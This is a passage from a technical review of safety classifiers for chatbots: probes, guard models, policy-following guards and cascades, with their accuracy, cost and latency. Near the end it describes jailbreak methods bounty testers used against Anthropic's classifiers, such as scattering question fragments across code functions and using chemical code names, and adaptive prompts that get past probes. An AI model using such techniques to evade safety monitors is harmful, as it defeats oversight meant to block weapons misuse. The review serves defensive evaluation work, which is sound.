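A developer can give the new category its own output, as LionGuard 2 does for each of its six. If the categories share no trainable layers, the old outputs do not change. The developer still needs to recheck the old training texts. If the new category is romance scams, for example, some texts labelled "safe" may be scams that nobody was looking for, and a head trained on them would learn to let scams through.

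A few dozen examples may be enough to train a head for a new category, according to *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues, 2024). Its method, Layer Enhanced Classification, cuts off a language model at a middle layer and trains a linear classifier on the hidden state there. These heads outperformed GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, with as few as 20 examples when separating safe content from unsafe, and 50 when classifying content into several categories. A head on Llama Guard 3 8B's hidden states reached an F1 of 0.82 with 15 examples, while the guard's own verdicts scored 0.71. SIREN's head later produced a similar gain on the same guard.

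The unsafe test texts all came from one source, SALAD, a collection of harmful prompts, and the safe ones all came from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A head on a model with half a billion weights matched GPT-4o's score of 0.82 after only five examples. Five examples can hardly show what a harm policy covers, but they may be enough for the head to learn to tell prompts written for a safety test from everyday chat. GPT-4o and Llama Guard received no examples, so they could not learn this difference.

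The category results are weaker than they look. With 35 training examples, the same small model scored 0.45 on a task with 65 harm categories plus "safe", just ahead of GPT-4o's 0.44. But about half of the 35 examples were safe, so the head was trained on at most about 18 of the 65 harm categories. The measure was weighted F1, which weights each class by its share of the test texts, and half of those texts were safe. A classifier that recognised every safe text but put every harmful one in the wrong harm category would therefore score 0.50.

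With up to 3,000 training examples, the score rose to 0.72. Even if the head recognised the safe texts perfectly, its average F1 on the harm categories must have been at least 0.44. The head could therefore meaningfully distinguish 65 kinds of harm after training on an average of about 23 examples of each, but not well enough for an operator who wants to treat each kind differently.

Sawtell and colleagues' other task is a better test because its harmful and harmless texts come from the same dataset. The head had to detect prompt injections, which the dataset defines as attempts to change the behaviour that a chatbot's instructions prescribe. At layer 12 of the small model, the head needed 55 examples to match GPT-4o's score of 0.92, compared with 900 at the first layer and 1,000 at the last. However, the team compared layers on a test set of 1,700 texts, so a developer with only 55 examples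 would have trouble finding the best layer.

Scores also fluctuated when there were fewer than 100 examples, with a sharp drop at around 40 in the injection task. The number of examples needed is defined as the point where the score first passes the competing model's, so a chance fluctuation can make that number too low. Sawtell and colleagues recommend cross-validation, which gave steadier estimates.

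Developers often have very few examples of a new harm but plenty of harmless text. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tested probes trained on 1 to 10 positive examples. On average, using many negative examples worked better than using equal numbers of positives and negatives. Having a language model write variations on the positives helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but too many variations made the probes worse. Probes on larger models needed fewer positives. The tasks were detecting spam and dishonesty, so it is uncertain how well the numbers apply to new categories of harm.

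There is little other evidence on fine categories, because most probe studies test only whether harmful text can be separated from harmless text. These include *Safety Beyond the Interface*, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* and the SIREN paper. A vector that separates the two well might still confuse fraud with harassment, and these tests wouldn't show it.

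### Adding examples to a reference bank

A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training. It stores labelled examples and classifies a new text by the labels of the examples most similar to it. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) applies this method to the hidden states of an unmodified language model. The recommended set of stored examples has 50 allowed and 50 prohibited prompts.

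Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the calculation. The method takes the last token's hidden state at nine layers. At each layer, it finds the 13 stored examples at the smallest cosine distance and computes

score = Σ (yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (1 / dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the distance to example i, and yᵢ is 1 if that example is prohibited and 0 if it is allowed. With only three neighbours, two prohibited ones at distances 0.2 and 0.4 and an allowed one at 0.5, the score would be 7.5 / 9.5, or 0.79. The method then averages the layers' scores, giving more weight to layers where the two classes lie far apart relative to their spread. It does the same with text embeddings from a small separate model. If either of the two results is clearly further from 0.5, that one decides, and otherwise the method blends them.

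Adding romance scams means adding examples of them to the bank, but a handful may not be enough. If the bank contains five scams, at most five of the 13 neighbours can be scams. If the other eight are allowed texts at the same distance, the score is 0.38. To raise it above 0.5, the scams would have to be more than 1.6 times closer than the allowed texts. A developer can use fewer neighbours, but then a single mislabelled example has more effect on the score.

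Mindgard reports that kNNGuard averaged an F1 of 87.4% over six domains, against 82.7% for a fine-tuned NVIDIA guard that checks whether prompts are on topic. Three of the domains test whether a prompt is on topic, for example whether it belongs in a coding assistant, and kNNGuard scored 95% to 99% on them. Its average on the other three (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) was about 77%, assuming all six domains count equally. The method seems much better at recognising a subject than at recognising harm, so it suits a new category better if the category has its own vocabulary.

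Building a bank from 13,854 prompts took 6.9 minutes, while LoRA fine-tuning of the same model took almost seven hours. This comparison is fairer than one based on the eight seconds for 100 prompts, and building the bank is still about 60 times faster.

Ronchetti tested the method on Aegis 2.0 with two models of about 4 billion weights. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Input to the classifier | Short prompts | Long prompts | Long prompts, with a second bank |
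|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.742 | 0.554 | 0.722 |
| Hidden states and embeddings | 0.778 | 0.721 | 0.886 |

Short prompts have up to 256 tokens and long ones more than 1,000. The stored examples were all short, and hidden states change with the length of a text, so long prompts didn't closely resemble any of them. Adding a second bank of long examples recovered much of the lost performance. Length affected the embeddings less because the embedding model processes only the first 256 tokens, but it would therefore miss a harmful request placed later. The test doesn't reveal this weakness because the long harmful prompts in Aegis tend to be harmful throughout. A category added this way needs examples of every length the classifier will receive.

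### Editing the written policy

A guard that follows a policy supplied at run time needs no training examples to cover a new category. The operator writes a definition of romance scams, for example, adds it to the prompt, and can revise it the same day if the guard flags the wrong texts. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator can also read the model's reasoning to see which phrase in the definition caused a mistake.

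OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right in 46.3% of cases on an internal OpenAI benchmark with several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.

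For *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 conversations with the help of language models and paired each with three policies. The first has about 16 rules that apply independently. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. One exception replaces a privacy rule with a different duty when the user faces an urgent deadline. The third policy has about 33 rules and uses invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. An answer counts as correct only if it names every broken rule and no others.

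| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| FlexGuard 8B, one rule at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard 8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Checking one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score on rules with exceptions from 2% to 42%. The model seems able to apply a rule but not to keep track of 29 at once. However, the researchers had already matched the exceptions to their rules, and an operator would have to do the same.

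The scoring is harsh because it requires all 16 rules to be judged correctly, so accuracy per rule is more relevant to someone adding a single category. If mistakes on different rules were independent, getting all 16 right in 46.5% of conversations would correspond to about 95% accuracy per rule. The same calculation gives about 93% for the invented concepts. Both figures are respectable, but the conversations break about a third of the independent rules, far more than ordinary traffic would. An error rate of even a few per cent on harmless requests would produce too many false alarms for most chatbots.

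Zhang and colleagues found that a common mistake on independent rules was to react to a keyword without checking who was speaking. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes judged that the chatbot had endorsed a claim when the chatbot had quoted or denied it. Heads also have trouble with trigger words, so giving a model a definition doesn't remove the problem.

Many guards can't be extended to new categories by editing the policy. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3Guard 4B on DynaBench, a set of conversations with user-defined rules. The model caught 1.87% of the violations, which is consistent with 5 out of 267. Qwen3Guard was trained on a fixed list of categories that doesn't include rules such as a ban on emojis. Llama Guard's training is more promising because its developers deleted random categories from the policy in the input, but learning to ignore a deleted category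 doesn't necessarily teach a model to apply a new one.

Developers can train a guard specifically to follow new policies. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced both DynaBench and a family of guards for it. Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard on 10,939 records, mostly of AI agents at work, including pairs in which the agent does the same thing but the policy differs. For example, sending a document may be allowed under one policy but violate the other. The table gives accuracy, on which guessing would score about 50%.

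| Guard | DynaBench | AdaptiveSafety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 51.6% | 59.0% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| AdaGuard 4B | 71.8% | 89.3% |

AdaptiveSafety is AdaGuard's own benchmark, and each of the two trained guards did best on the benchmark its developers had built. Guards therefore also follow a written policy less well when it contains unfamiliar kinds of rules. Operators should test such a guard on their own policies instead of relying on a published score.

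The paired records also show that a head that receives only the text can't apply different rules to it, because it always gives the same text the same verdict. A company that serves a thousand customers with different rules would need a thousand heads, each trained on its own examples, while one policy-following guard could serve all the customers.

Putting the policy into the frozen model's input may offer a way around this. Paper Notes' *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* summarises a method that needs the policy text and a small number of examples. It computes

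score = ‖W(h − μ)‖

where h is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state of compliant examples, and W rescales the space so that compliant examples vary equally in every direction. A high score means that a text is unlike the compliant ones. The reported F1 on DynaBench is 86.0%, which is 9.1 points above fine-tuned guards. A method like this could also flag compliant texts that are merely unusual, so the compliant examples need to be varied.

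Editing a policy reduces the need for training examples but not for test examples. Suppose the operator tests the new definition on ten romance scams and the guard catches all ten. At the 95% confidence level, the true catch rate could still be as low as 74%. To show with the same confidence that the catch rate is above 95%, the operator needs to test 59 scams with no misses. A refitted head needs just as many test examples, in addition to its training examples.

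A developer can also combine the two approaches by having a policy-following guard label a few thousand texts from the operator's traffic and training a head on those labels, much as LionGuard 2's developers did with labels from three general-purpose models. The head will learn the guard's mistakes too, so people should check a sample of the labels before training.

### Category names as input

GLiGuard, the small fine-tuned encoder, takes as input a list of category names and descriptions, followed by the text to be judged. Each name has a marker before it. Every token in an encoder can attend to every other, so the marker's final hidden state combines information about its category, the other categories and the text. A small network turns each marker's hidden state into a score, and the model outputs every category that scores at least 0.5.

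Since GLiGuard scores every category with the same network, a developer could add "romance scams" to the list without changing the architecture. Whether the model would apply the new label correctly is untested. Zaratiana and colleagues trained it on 14 harm categories and 11 kinds of jailbreak, using labels from GPT-4.1, and they leave other lists of categories to future work. Their main benchmarks test only the distinction between harmful and harmless content. GLiGuard averaged 87.7 on prompts and 82.7 on responses in these benchmarks, compared with 88.7 and 84.1 for Qwen3Guard 8B. For now, the safest assumption is that a new category needs new training examples.

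Zaratiana and colleagues compared GLiGuard's safe-or-unsafe output alone with a rule that also flags a text if any harm category applies. The rule raised F1 on HarmBench from 95.8 to 99.0 but lowered it on OpenAI Moderation from 73.0 to 69.0 because it produced more false alarms. With such a rule, every added category is another chance to flag a harmless text. If 14 categories each had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and no two flagged the same harmless text, the combined rate would be 1.4%. A developer who adds a category to any classifier that uses this rule may therefore have to raise the thresholds of the existing categories.

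### Fine-tuning the guard again

Fine-tuning can add a category that the guard can't detect from a description, or teach it a new skill. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard into AdaGuard raised its accuracy on DynaBench by 20 points, even though the training data came from other sources. But fine-tuning also changes the weights used for the old categories, which can make the guard worse at detecting them.

In an extreme case, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026, *When Safety Geometry Collapses*) fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, none chosen to be harmful. Granite Guardian, IBM's guard, "refused" 85% of harmful prompts before the fine-tuning and none afterwards, when its last layer gave harmful and harmless prompts almost identical vectors. Hossain and colleagues think guards store the distinction in only a few directions, so a small change can erase it.

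The experiment provides little evidence about adding a category, because the training data contained no safety verdicts. The guards learned to answer requests, such as those for recipes, and may well stop writing "unsafe" as a result. The measure is also odd, because guards are built to give verdicts and the researchers searched their answers to 20 harmful prompts for words of refusal. The unmodified Llama Guard 3 used refusal words for only 5% of the prompts, and fine-tuning raised this to 15%.

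The hidden states are better evidence, and their results are more mixed. Hossain and colleagues measured the distance between the average harmful and harmless vectors, relative to the spread within each group. At the last layer, this ratio fell from 0.62 to 0.47 for Llama Guard and rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, for WildGuard. It fell to zero only for Granite Guardian. That is surprising after fewer than 200 small LoRA updates, and a numerical fault might explain it.

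As a remedy, they also tried penalising changes in the hidden states of 80 harmful and harmless prompts during fine-tuning, but only along the directions that best separated the two groups. With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts. A simpler precaution is to mix examples of the old categories into the new training data, although an operator who downloaded the guard may not have the original data. In either case, the operator should rerun the tests for every old category before deploying the new weights.

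## Cost, latency and running the two in sequence

A classifier's running cost depends mainly on whether it needs its own forward pass, which is a run of the text through a language model's layers. A probe on the guarded chatbot needs no extra pass, because the chatbot has to process the text anyway. A guard model needs one for every text it checks, and so does a frozen model run only for classification, such as LionGuard 2's embedding model or an open chat model with a head on it. Papers on frozen representations tend to quote the savings from a shared pass, which an operator gets only if the head is attached to the guarded chatbot.

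### Operations per token

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the arithmetic for a linear probe. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number in the hidden states, so with L layers of d numbers it needs

operations per token = 2 × L × d

The paper's example is Gemma 3 27B, with L = 46 layers and d = 4,096 numbers per layer, for which the probe needs about 377,000 operations. A model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token, so a guard built on the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The example's dimensions are probably too small, since the released Gemma 3 27B appears to have 62 layers of 5,376 numbers. With those dimensions, the probe would need about 667,000 operations and the guard 12,000 times as many. Either way, the probe adds roughly a thousandth of one per cent to the 54 billion operations that the 27-billion-weight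 model does per token.

A frozen model that runs only for classification saves far less compute, because it also needs 2N operations per token. It doesn't write a verdict or process a written harm policy, and if the probe is on the middle layer, deleting the layers above it halves the compute. Otherwise it needs about as much compute as a guard model of the same size.

### Measured delays

Llorente-Saguer timed several classifiers on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Adding a probe to a pass that the model was already making took about 4 milliseconds. Running a model just for the probe took 26 milliseconds, and guards with 7 to 9 billion weights took 50 to 90 milliseconds. The 26-millisecond figure is probably for a smaller model than the guards, since most of the study's probes are on models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion weights. A frozen model with 8 billion weights would presumably take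 about as long as a guard of the same size that writes a single token.

In *NEUROFILTER*, Das and Fioretto (2026) measured how much filtering delays an AI agent's replies. Their probe detects attempts to make the agent reveal private information to someone who shouldn't have it, such as a medical detail meant only for a doctor. On an agent with 7 billion weights, the probe added 0.055 milliseconds per prompt and Llama Guard 4 added 381 milliseconds. A complete reply took 6.031 seconds without a filter and about the same with the probe. With Llama Guard 4, it took 6.412 seconds, or 6% longer.

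The extra 0.381 seconds is exactly Llama Guard's own running time, so the agent apparently waited for the verdict before it started work. It doesn't have to wait, since Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small guard can check a prompt in parallel with the chatbot without delaying the first token of the reply. The user may then not notice the check, though the operator still pays for the guard's compute.

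A probe also can't classify a prompt until the guarded model has processed it up to the probe's layer. In Das and Fioretto's test with a 7-billion-weight agent, the probe stopped an attack after 90 milliseconds and Llama Guard after 497. In their test of longer conversations, which used a 32-billion-weight agent, the probe took 632 milliseconds and Llama Guard took 549. Running the larger agent probably accounts for most of the probe's time.

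Probes have a clearer speed advantage when they monitor a response. A probe can score each token as soon as the chatbot has computed that token's hidden states, while a separate guard needs at least one more pass of its own. Anthropic's exchange classifiers limit this extra work by storing their computations for earlier tokens and checking new ones in batches.

Attention probes look more expensive for this job, because every new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that a probe can avoid recomputing them. In the notation used earlier for attention probes, it only has to keep two running sums:

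Aₙ = Aₙ₋₁ + exp(q · hₙ) (v · hₙ)

Bₙ = Bₙ₋₁ + exp(q · hₙ)

The score after n tokens is Aₙ / Bₙ, so each new token costs the same however long the text is.

Two of the designs in Anthropic's first study are less cheap, although they share most of the guarded model's pass. Cunningham and colleagues put the costs of the suffix probe and the retrained last layer at about 3% and 4.25% of the guarded model's compute, and the added question that both rely on can delay the reply. (The second figure is only illustrative, because the true one depends on details of the model that Anthropic keeps confidential.)

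### Access to hidden states

A company that rents its chatbot and receives only text can't get the savings of a shared pass. An operator that runs its own chatbot can, but it has to change the serving software to send the hidden states to the probe, and such changes can introduce bugs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports finding during development that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks, because even a perfect classifier does nothing if the software fails to call it. The paper recommends testing the system end to end.

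Anthropic recomputed the hidden states while training its all-layer probe. For single-layer probes, Kramár and colleagues recommend saving the hidden states to disk once, which lets them try new probe designs on small machines without running Gemini again.

### SIREN's fourfold saving

Jiao and colleagues report that guard models need about four times as much compute as SIREN. Their appendix assumes a 128-token input and a guard that writes four tokens, and calculates the guard's cost as the sum, over the four written tokens, of

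2N + (a much smaller amount for attention)

This leaves out the cost of processing the 128 input tokens. The formula for SIREN counts only its small head, on the assumption that the chatbot has already computed the hidden states.

For Qwen3-4B, these two formulas give a ratio of over 1,000, not four. The guard needs about 32 billion operations, while SIREN's head, with 14 million parameters, needs about 28 million. The ratio is four only if SIREN's total also includes one pass of the underlying model, counted as though the input were a single token long.

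The saving in computation depends on whether the underlying model runs only for SIREN or also serves the chatbot. If it runs only for SIREN, both systems must process the 128 input tokens, which takes about a trillion operations. That pass also produces the guard's first output token, and the other three add 24 billion operations, or about 2%, so the fourfold figure is much too high. (With a 200-token prompt, even four additional passes would add only 2%.) If SIREN is attached to the chatbot, it adds only 28 million operations, compared with the guard's trillion. That is a ratio of about 37,000, so the fourfold figure is much too low.

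Output tokens matter more for time than for compute, because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once but has to write its answer one token at a time. The table gives the time per text measured by Liu and colleagues, who processed eight texts at once and divided the total time by eight.

| Guard | Tokens written | Milliseconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.1 | 29 |
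| Llama Guard 4 12B | 3.4 | 62 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 12.4 | 33 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 12.5 | 64 |
| REALGUARD 8B | 14.7 | 57 |
| WildGuard 7B | 20.9 | 74 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 285.2 | 792 |

GuardReasoner generates 282 more tokens than Llama Guard 3, a model of the same size, and takes 763 milliseconds longer, or 2.7 milliseconds per extra token. At that rate, the three tokens of a Llama Guard verdict take up over a quarter of its 29 milliseconds. A head would save some of this time because it doesn't need a written verdict, but so would stopping the guard after reading the probability of its first token. A guard that generates fewer tokens isn't always faster, though. YuFeng-XGuard 8B generates 1.3 tokens before it can stop and took 34 milliseconds, so other differences between guards also affect latency.

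Using a smaller guard reduces compute more than it reduces latency. The smallest Qwen3Guard has about a thirteenth of the weights of the largest but still takes half as long. Generating written reasoning takes by far the most time. REALGUARD replaces GuardReasoner's explanations with hidden states, which makes it 14 times as fast. It can still write an explanation when an auditor asks for one, which takes another 245 milliseconds.

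### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

An operator doesn't have to choose between a probe and a guard. In a cascade, a cheap first classifier scores every text, and only texts above a threshold go on to an expensive second one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost as

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and f is the share of harmless texts that the first one passes on. They leave harmful texts out because these are too rare to affect the bill. Suppose the first stage is a probe that costs 0.1% of the guarded model's compute, the second is a guard that costs 25%, and f is 5.5%. The total is 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%, which makes the cascade 17 times cheaper than running the guard on everything.

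The 0.1% is Cunningham and colleagues' illustrative figure, and it is far too high by the arithmetic for Gemma. The overestimate hardly affects the total, because the guard uses almost all of the compute. An operator can therefore reduce the total substantially only by passing fewer texts to the second stage or using a guard that needs less compute.

When the first stage is a guard instead, it can account for most of the compute. Before Anthropic used probes, it built a cascade in which a small guard checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a guard that needed three times as much compute. If the larger guard uses 1 unit of compute per text, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.10, or 0.43, and the small guard accounts for 77% of that. Replacing the small guard with a probe that passes on 5.5% of traffic reduces the total to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction. *Constitutional Classifiers++*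 also reports the 77% share and the eightfold reduction.

A cascade can also be slightly more accurate than its second stage alone. Cunningham and colleagues used their strongest classifier, the fully fine-tuned guarded model, as the second stage and tried different first stages. The moving-average probe and the retrained last layer worked best. They cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy, and accuracy rose at some thresholds.

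The improvement arises because the two classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose the strong classifier wrongly flags 20 of 10,000 harmless prompts, and the probe gives low scores to eight of those 20. The cascade clears those eight, leaving 12 false alarms. If the probe also gives low scores to very few of the attacks that the strong classifier would have caught, the cascade performs better than the strong classifier alone. At a higher first-stage threshold, the cascade misses too many attacks. In Cunningham and colleagues' simple version, everything the first stage doesn't pass on counts as harmless, and with a high enough threshold this can be worse than using the first stage alone.

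### Letting the probe decide clear cases

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini uses a probe to clear prompts that score below one threshold and flag those that score above another. It sends only the prompts in between to a prompted language model.

To choose the thresholds, they start with every prompt going to the language model and then hand prompts over to the probe from both ends of its score range. Handing over the k lowest-scoring prompts changes the total error by

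L(k) = Σ (error if the probe clears prompt i − error if the language model decides)

with the sum over those k prompts. A matching sum, R(k), covers the highest-scoring prompts, which the probe flags. The procedure keeps taking prompts from whichever end adds less error for each call saved. Some of the changes are negative, because the language model makes mistakes that the probe doesn't. Total error therefore falls at first as the language model sees fewer prompts, and rises only when the probe starts to decide cases it is unsure about.

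A cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone while sending 8% of prompts to Flash. This gain depends on choosing which prompts to send. The probe's error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%, so sending a random 8% to Flash would have given about 2.59%. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the cost estimates ignored Pro's reasoning tokens.

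The size of the saving is less clear, somewhere between 12-fold and 50-fold. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts sent to Flash as about 3% instead of 8%, for what they describe as the same cascade. Elsewhere they report that a cascade beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which implies a share of about 2% and may refer to different thresholds. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. They also found the lowest-error point by plotting results on the test data, which makes it look a little better than an operator should expect.

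The lowest-error setting needs no randomness, but an operator with a fixed budget might want a cost between those of two pairs of thresholds. Assigning a random share of prompts to each pair would achieve this, but attackers could then resubmit a prompt until it got the more lenient pair.

### Why averaging the scores helps

In the systems described so far, the second classifier's verdict replaces the first one's. The team behind *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that it was better to keep both scores and average them:

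z = α z₁ + (1 − α) z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two classifiers' logits, and α sets their relative weights. The team compared several pairs on its recorded attacks. The probe combined with the guard built on Claude Haiku 4.5 let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either did alone. Combining the Haiku guard with the smaller guard helped only modestly, even though the smaller guard costs vastly more to run than the probe. The team chose α on the same attacks used for the comparison, which makes every pair look better than it would on new attacks, but the probe and the Haiku guard did almost as well with equal weights.

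Averaging helps most when the two classifiers make different mistakes. If their errors have the same variance s² and a correlation of ρ, the error of the plain average has variance

s² (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two scores removes only 5% of the variance if their correlation is 0.9, but 30% if it is 0.4. Suppose the threshold is zero, and the guard gives an attack −1 while the probe gives it +3. The average is +1, so the system catches an attack that the guard alone would have missed. With a second guard that also gave −1 in place of the probe, the average would be −1 and the attack would still be missed.

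The team compared how the classifiers ranked attacks and found that the probe agreed less with the Haiku guard than the two guards agreed with each other. All three were trained on the same exchanges, so the difference must come from the models. The probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden states of a larger model that was not fine-tuned for this task. The guards are smaller models with all their weights fine-tuned on the training data, and they may have fit the same quirks in it. That is a plausible explanation for their closer agreement, but a correlation can't confirm it.

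Combining classifiers doesn't always help. Jiao and colleagues trained a small network to combine the outputs of SIREN heads on different models. The best combination used heads on Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 1B and averaged 87.7, one point above the best single head. But pairing either Qwen head with the one on Llama 3.1 8B gave 85.2, less than any of those heads scored alone. Jiao and colleagues say such combinations still need much less compute than one guard model, but that claim relies on the fourfold figure. The three models in the best combination have about 5.6 billion weights between them, so running them separately would need over a third more compute than Qwen3Guard 4B.

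### Anthropic's complete system

Anthropic's production system combines the two methods. A linear probe monitors every exchange as the chatbot writes its response. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the guard built on Haiku 4.5, and the final score is

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_guard

The company tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, which recorded the system's verdicts without acting on them. The probe passed 5.5% of exchanges on to the next stage, and the complete system would have refused 0.05% of exchanges.

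Anthropic also paid outside testers up to $35,000 to attack this system and three earlier ones. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that works on more than five of the questions, with each answer containing at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table shows the results, with compute relative to the oldest system.

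| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompts and responses | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One guard for whole exchanges | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard averaged | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system costs about 40 times less than the single exchange guard. Newer models and faster software account for a factor of three by making the guard itself cheaper, and the cascade and the probe account for the remaining factor of about 14. Anthropic's original classifiers added 23% to the cost of running the chatbot. If the oldest system in the table also added about 23%, the production system adds less than 1%.

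The refusal rate improved less than it first appears. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the final system's 0.05% with 0.38% for the original classifiers, but the oldest system in the table, which uses the same design as the original, refused only 0.073%, and two of the systems refused less than the final one. The systems also protected different Claude models at different times, so some of the variation may reflect differences in traffic.

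The table is good evidence that the saving didn't make the system much easier to break, but weaker evidence that the production system is the most robust. Testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. They would have found at most one about 48% of the time if the system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two guards, and about 12% of the time even at the oldest system's rate. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but testers usually submit many variations on one idea, so the true uncertainty is larger. Between campaigns, the company also changed four of the eight questions, the payments and the information it gave testers.

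Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Participants in the bounty programme also found no such attack against the cascade of two guards, but outside experts later found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Testers attacked the oldest system with unusual formats. Some scattered the pieces of a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the chatbot to put them together. Others had the chatbot use code names, such as calling chemicals food flavourings, so that the response looked harmless to a guard that hadn't seen the prompt. These attacks also make the chatbot less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% correct to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The Anthropic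 team is worried by this difference because it suggests that attackers could find methods that harm the answers less.

### Attacks that pass the first stage

A cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage clears. If the probe forwards 98% of attacks to the guard and the guard catches 95% of those, the system catches 93%, and no improvement to the guard could raise that above 98%. The limit could be much lower against attackers who adapt, because they only have to find a style of prompt that the probe scores as harmless. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, adapted prompts got past a probe every time.

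Cunningham and colleagues warn about this and note that nobody had attacked their probes directly. The bounty programme for the production system partly fills this gap, because its testers had to get past a cascade that began with a probe. However, they could see only whether the system blocked them, not the probe's scores or weights.

Kramár and colleagues tested a monitor against an automated attacker, a language model that rewrote cyberattack requests as stories. An attempt counted as a success if it passed the monitor and produced an answer at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. The first attempt succeeded 20% of the time, and this rose to 26% after an automated search improved the attacker's instructions. Giving the attacker feedback over ten rounds worked less well than repeating the first round. For a request with a 20% chance of success, at least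 one of ten independent tries will succeed 89% of the time. An operator therefore can't judge a classifier only by its catch rate on single prompts, and has reason to look at accounts that keep triggering it.

Passing more texts to the second stage is a precaution that adds fairly little compute. In the example above, raising f from 5.5% to 10% would increase the total from 1.5% to 2.6% of the guarded model's compute. The operator can also send the guard a small random sample of the exchanges that the probe cleared. This won't stop many attacks, but the operator can use it to estimate what the probe is missing and to find examples for retraining it.

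### Probes in deployed products

Google uses probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that their findings had informed this deployment. They don't say which probe design Google chose or how many requests it flags. The published figures for Anthropic's production system come from the shadow deployment.

OpenAI uses a cascade with a different kind of first stage. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which cites the system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, a fast classifier first decides whether a text is about a high-risk subject such as biology, and a second classifier that needs more compute then checks the texts that are. An attacker can't get past the first stage just by making a biology question sound innocent, because innocent biology questions go to the second stage too. But the second stage then has to check every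 biology question, which would take a lot of compute for a chatbot with many biologists among its users.

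## What the results say about where safety information lies

A small head on a frozen model can detect harmful text about as well as many guard models do, but this doesn't show that the frozen model had already computed which text is harmful and the head only read out the result. Harm may be no easier to detect from the hidden states than from the words. The head may compute most of the classification itself, or it may detect something that merely tends to accompany harm. Even if the model does compute harmfulness, it may not use the result. *Safety Beyond the Interface* relies on the inference from detection performance when it concludes, from its probe's F1 scores alone, that safety-relevant information "already lives" in the hidden states in linearly separable form. The scores also can't show that the form is linear, because the probe is a six-layer network.

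### What a hidden state can hold

A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't contain more information about harm than the text does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues prove this for BERT's vectors in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They add that if no two sentences get the same vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentence. The same would be true of a network with random weights, so the presence of information about harmfulness in hidden states isn't evidence of what a model learned in training.

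Training can change how easy the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It contains everything the original does, but a reader with limited computing power can't use it. Decryption adds no information, yet afterwards the reader can understand the message. Xu and colleagues define the usable information in an input X about a label Y as

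I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here V is the set of classifiers available to the reader, such as all linear ones. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cross-entropy any of them can reach given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can reach without it.

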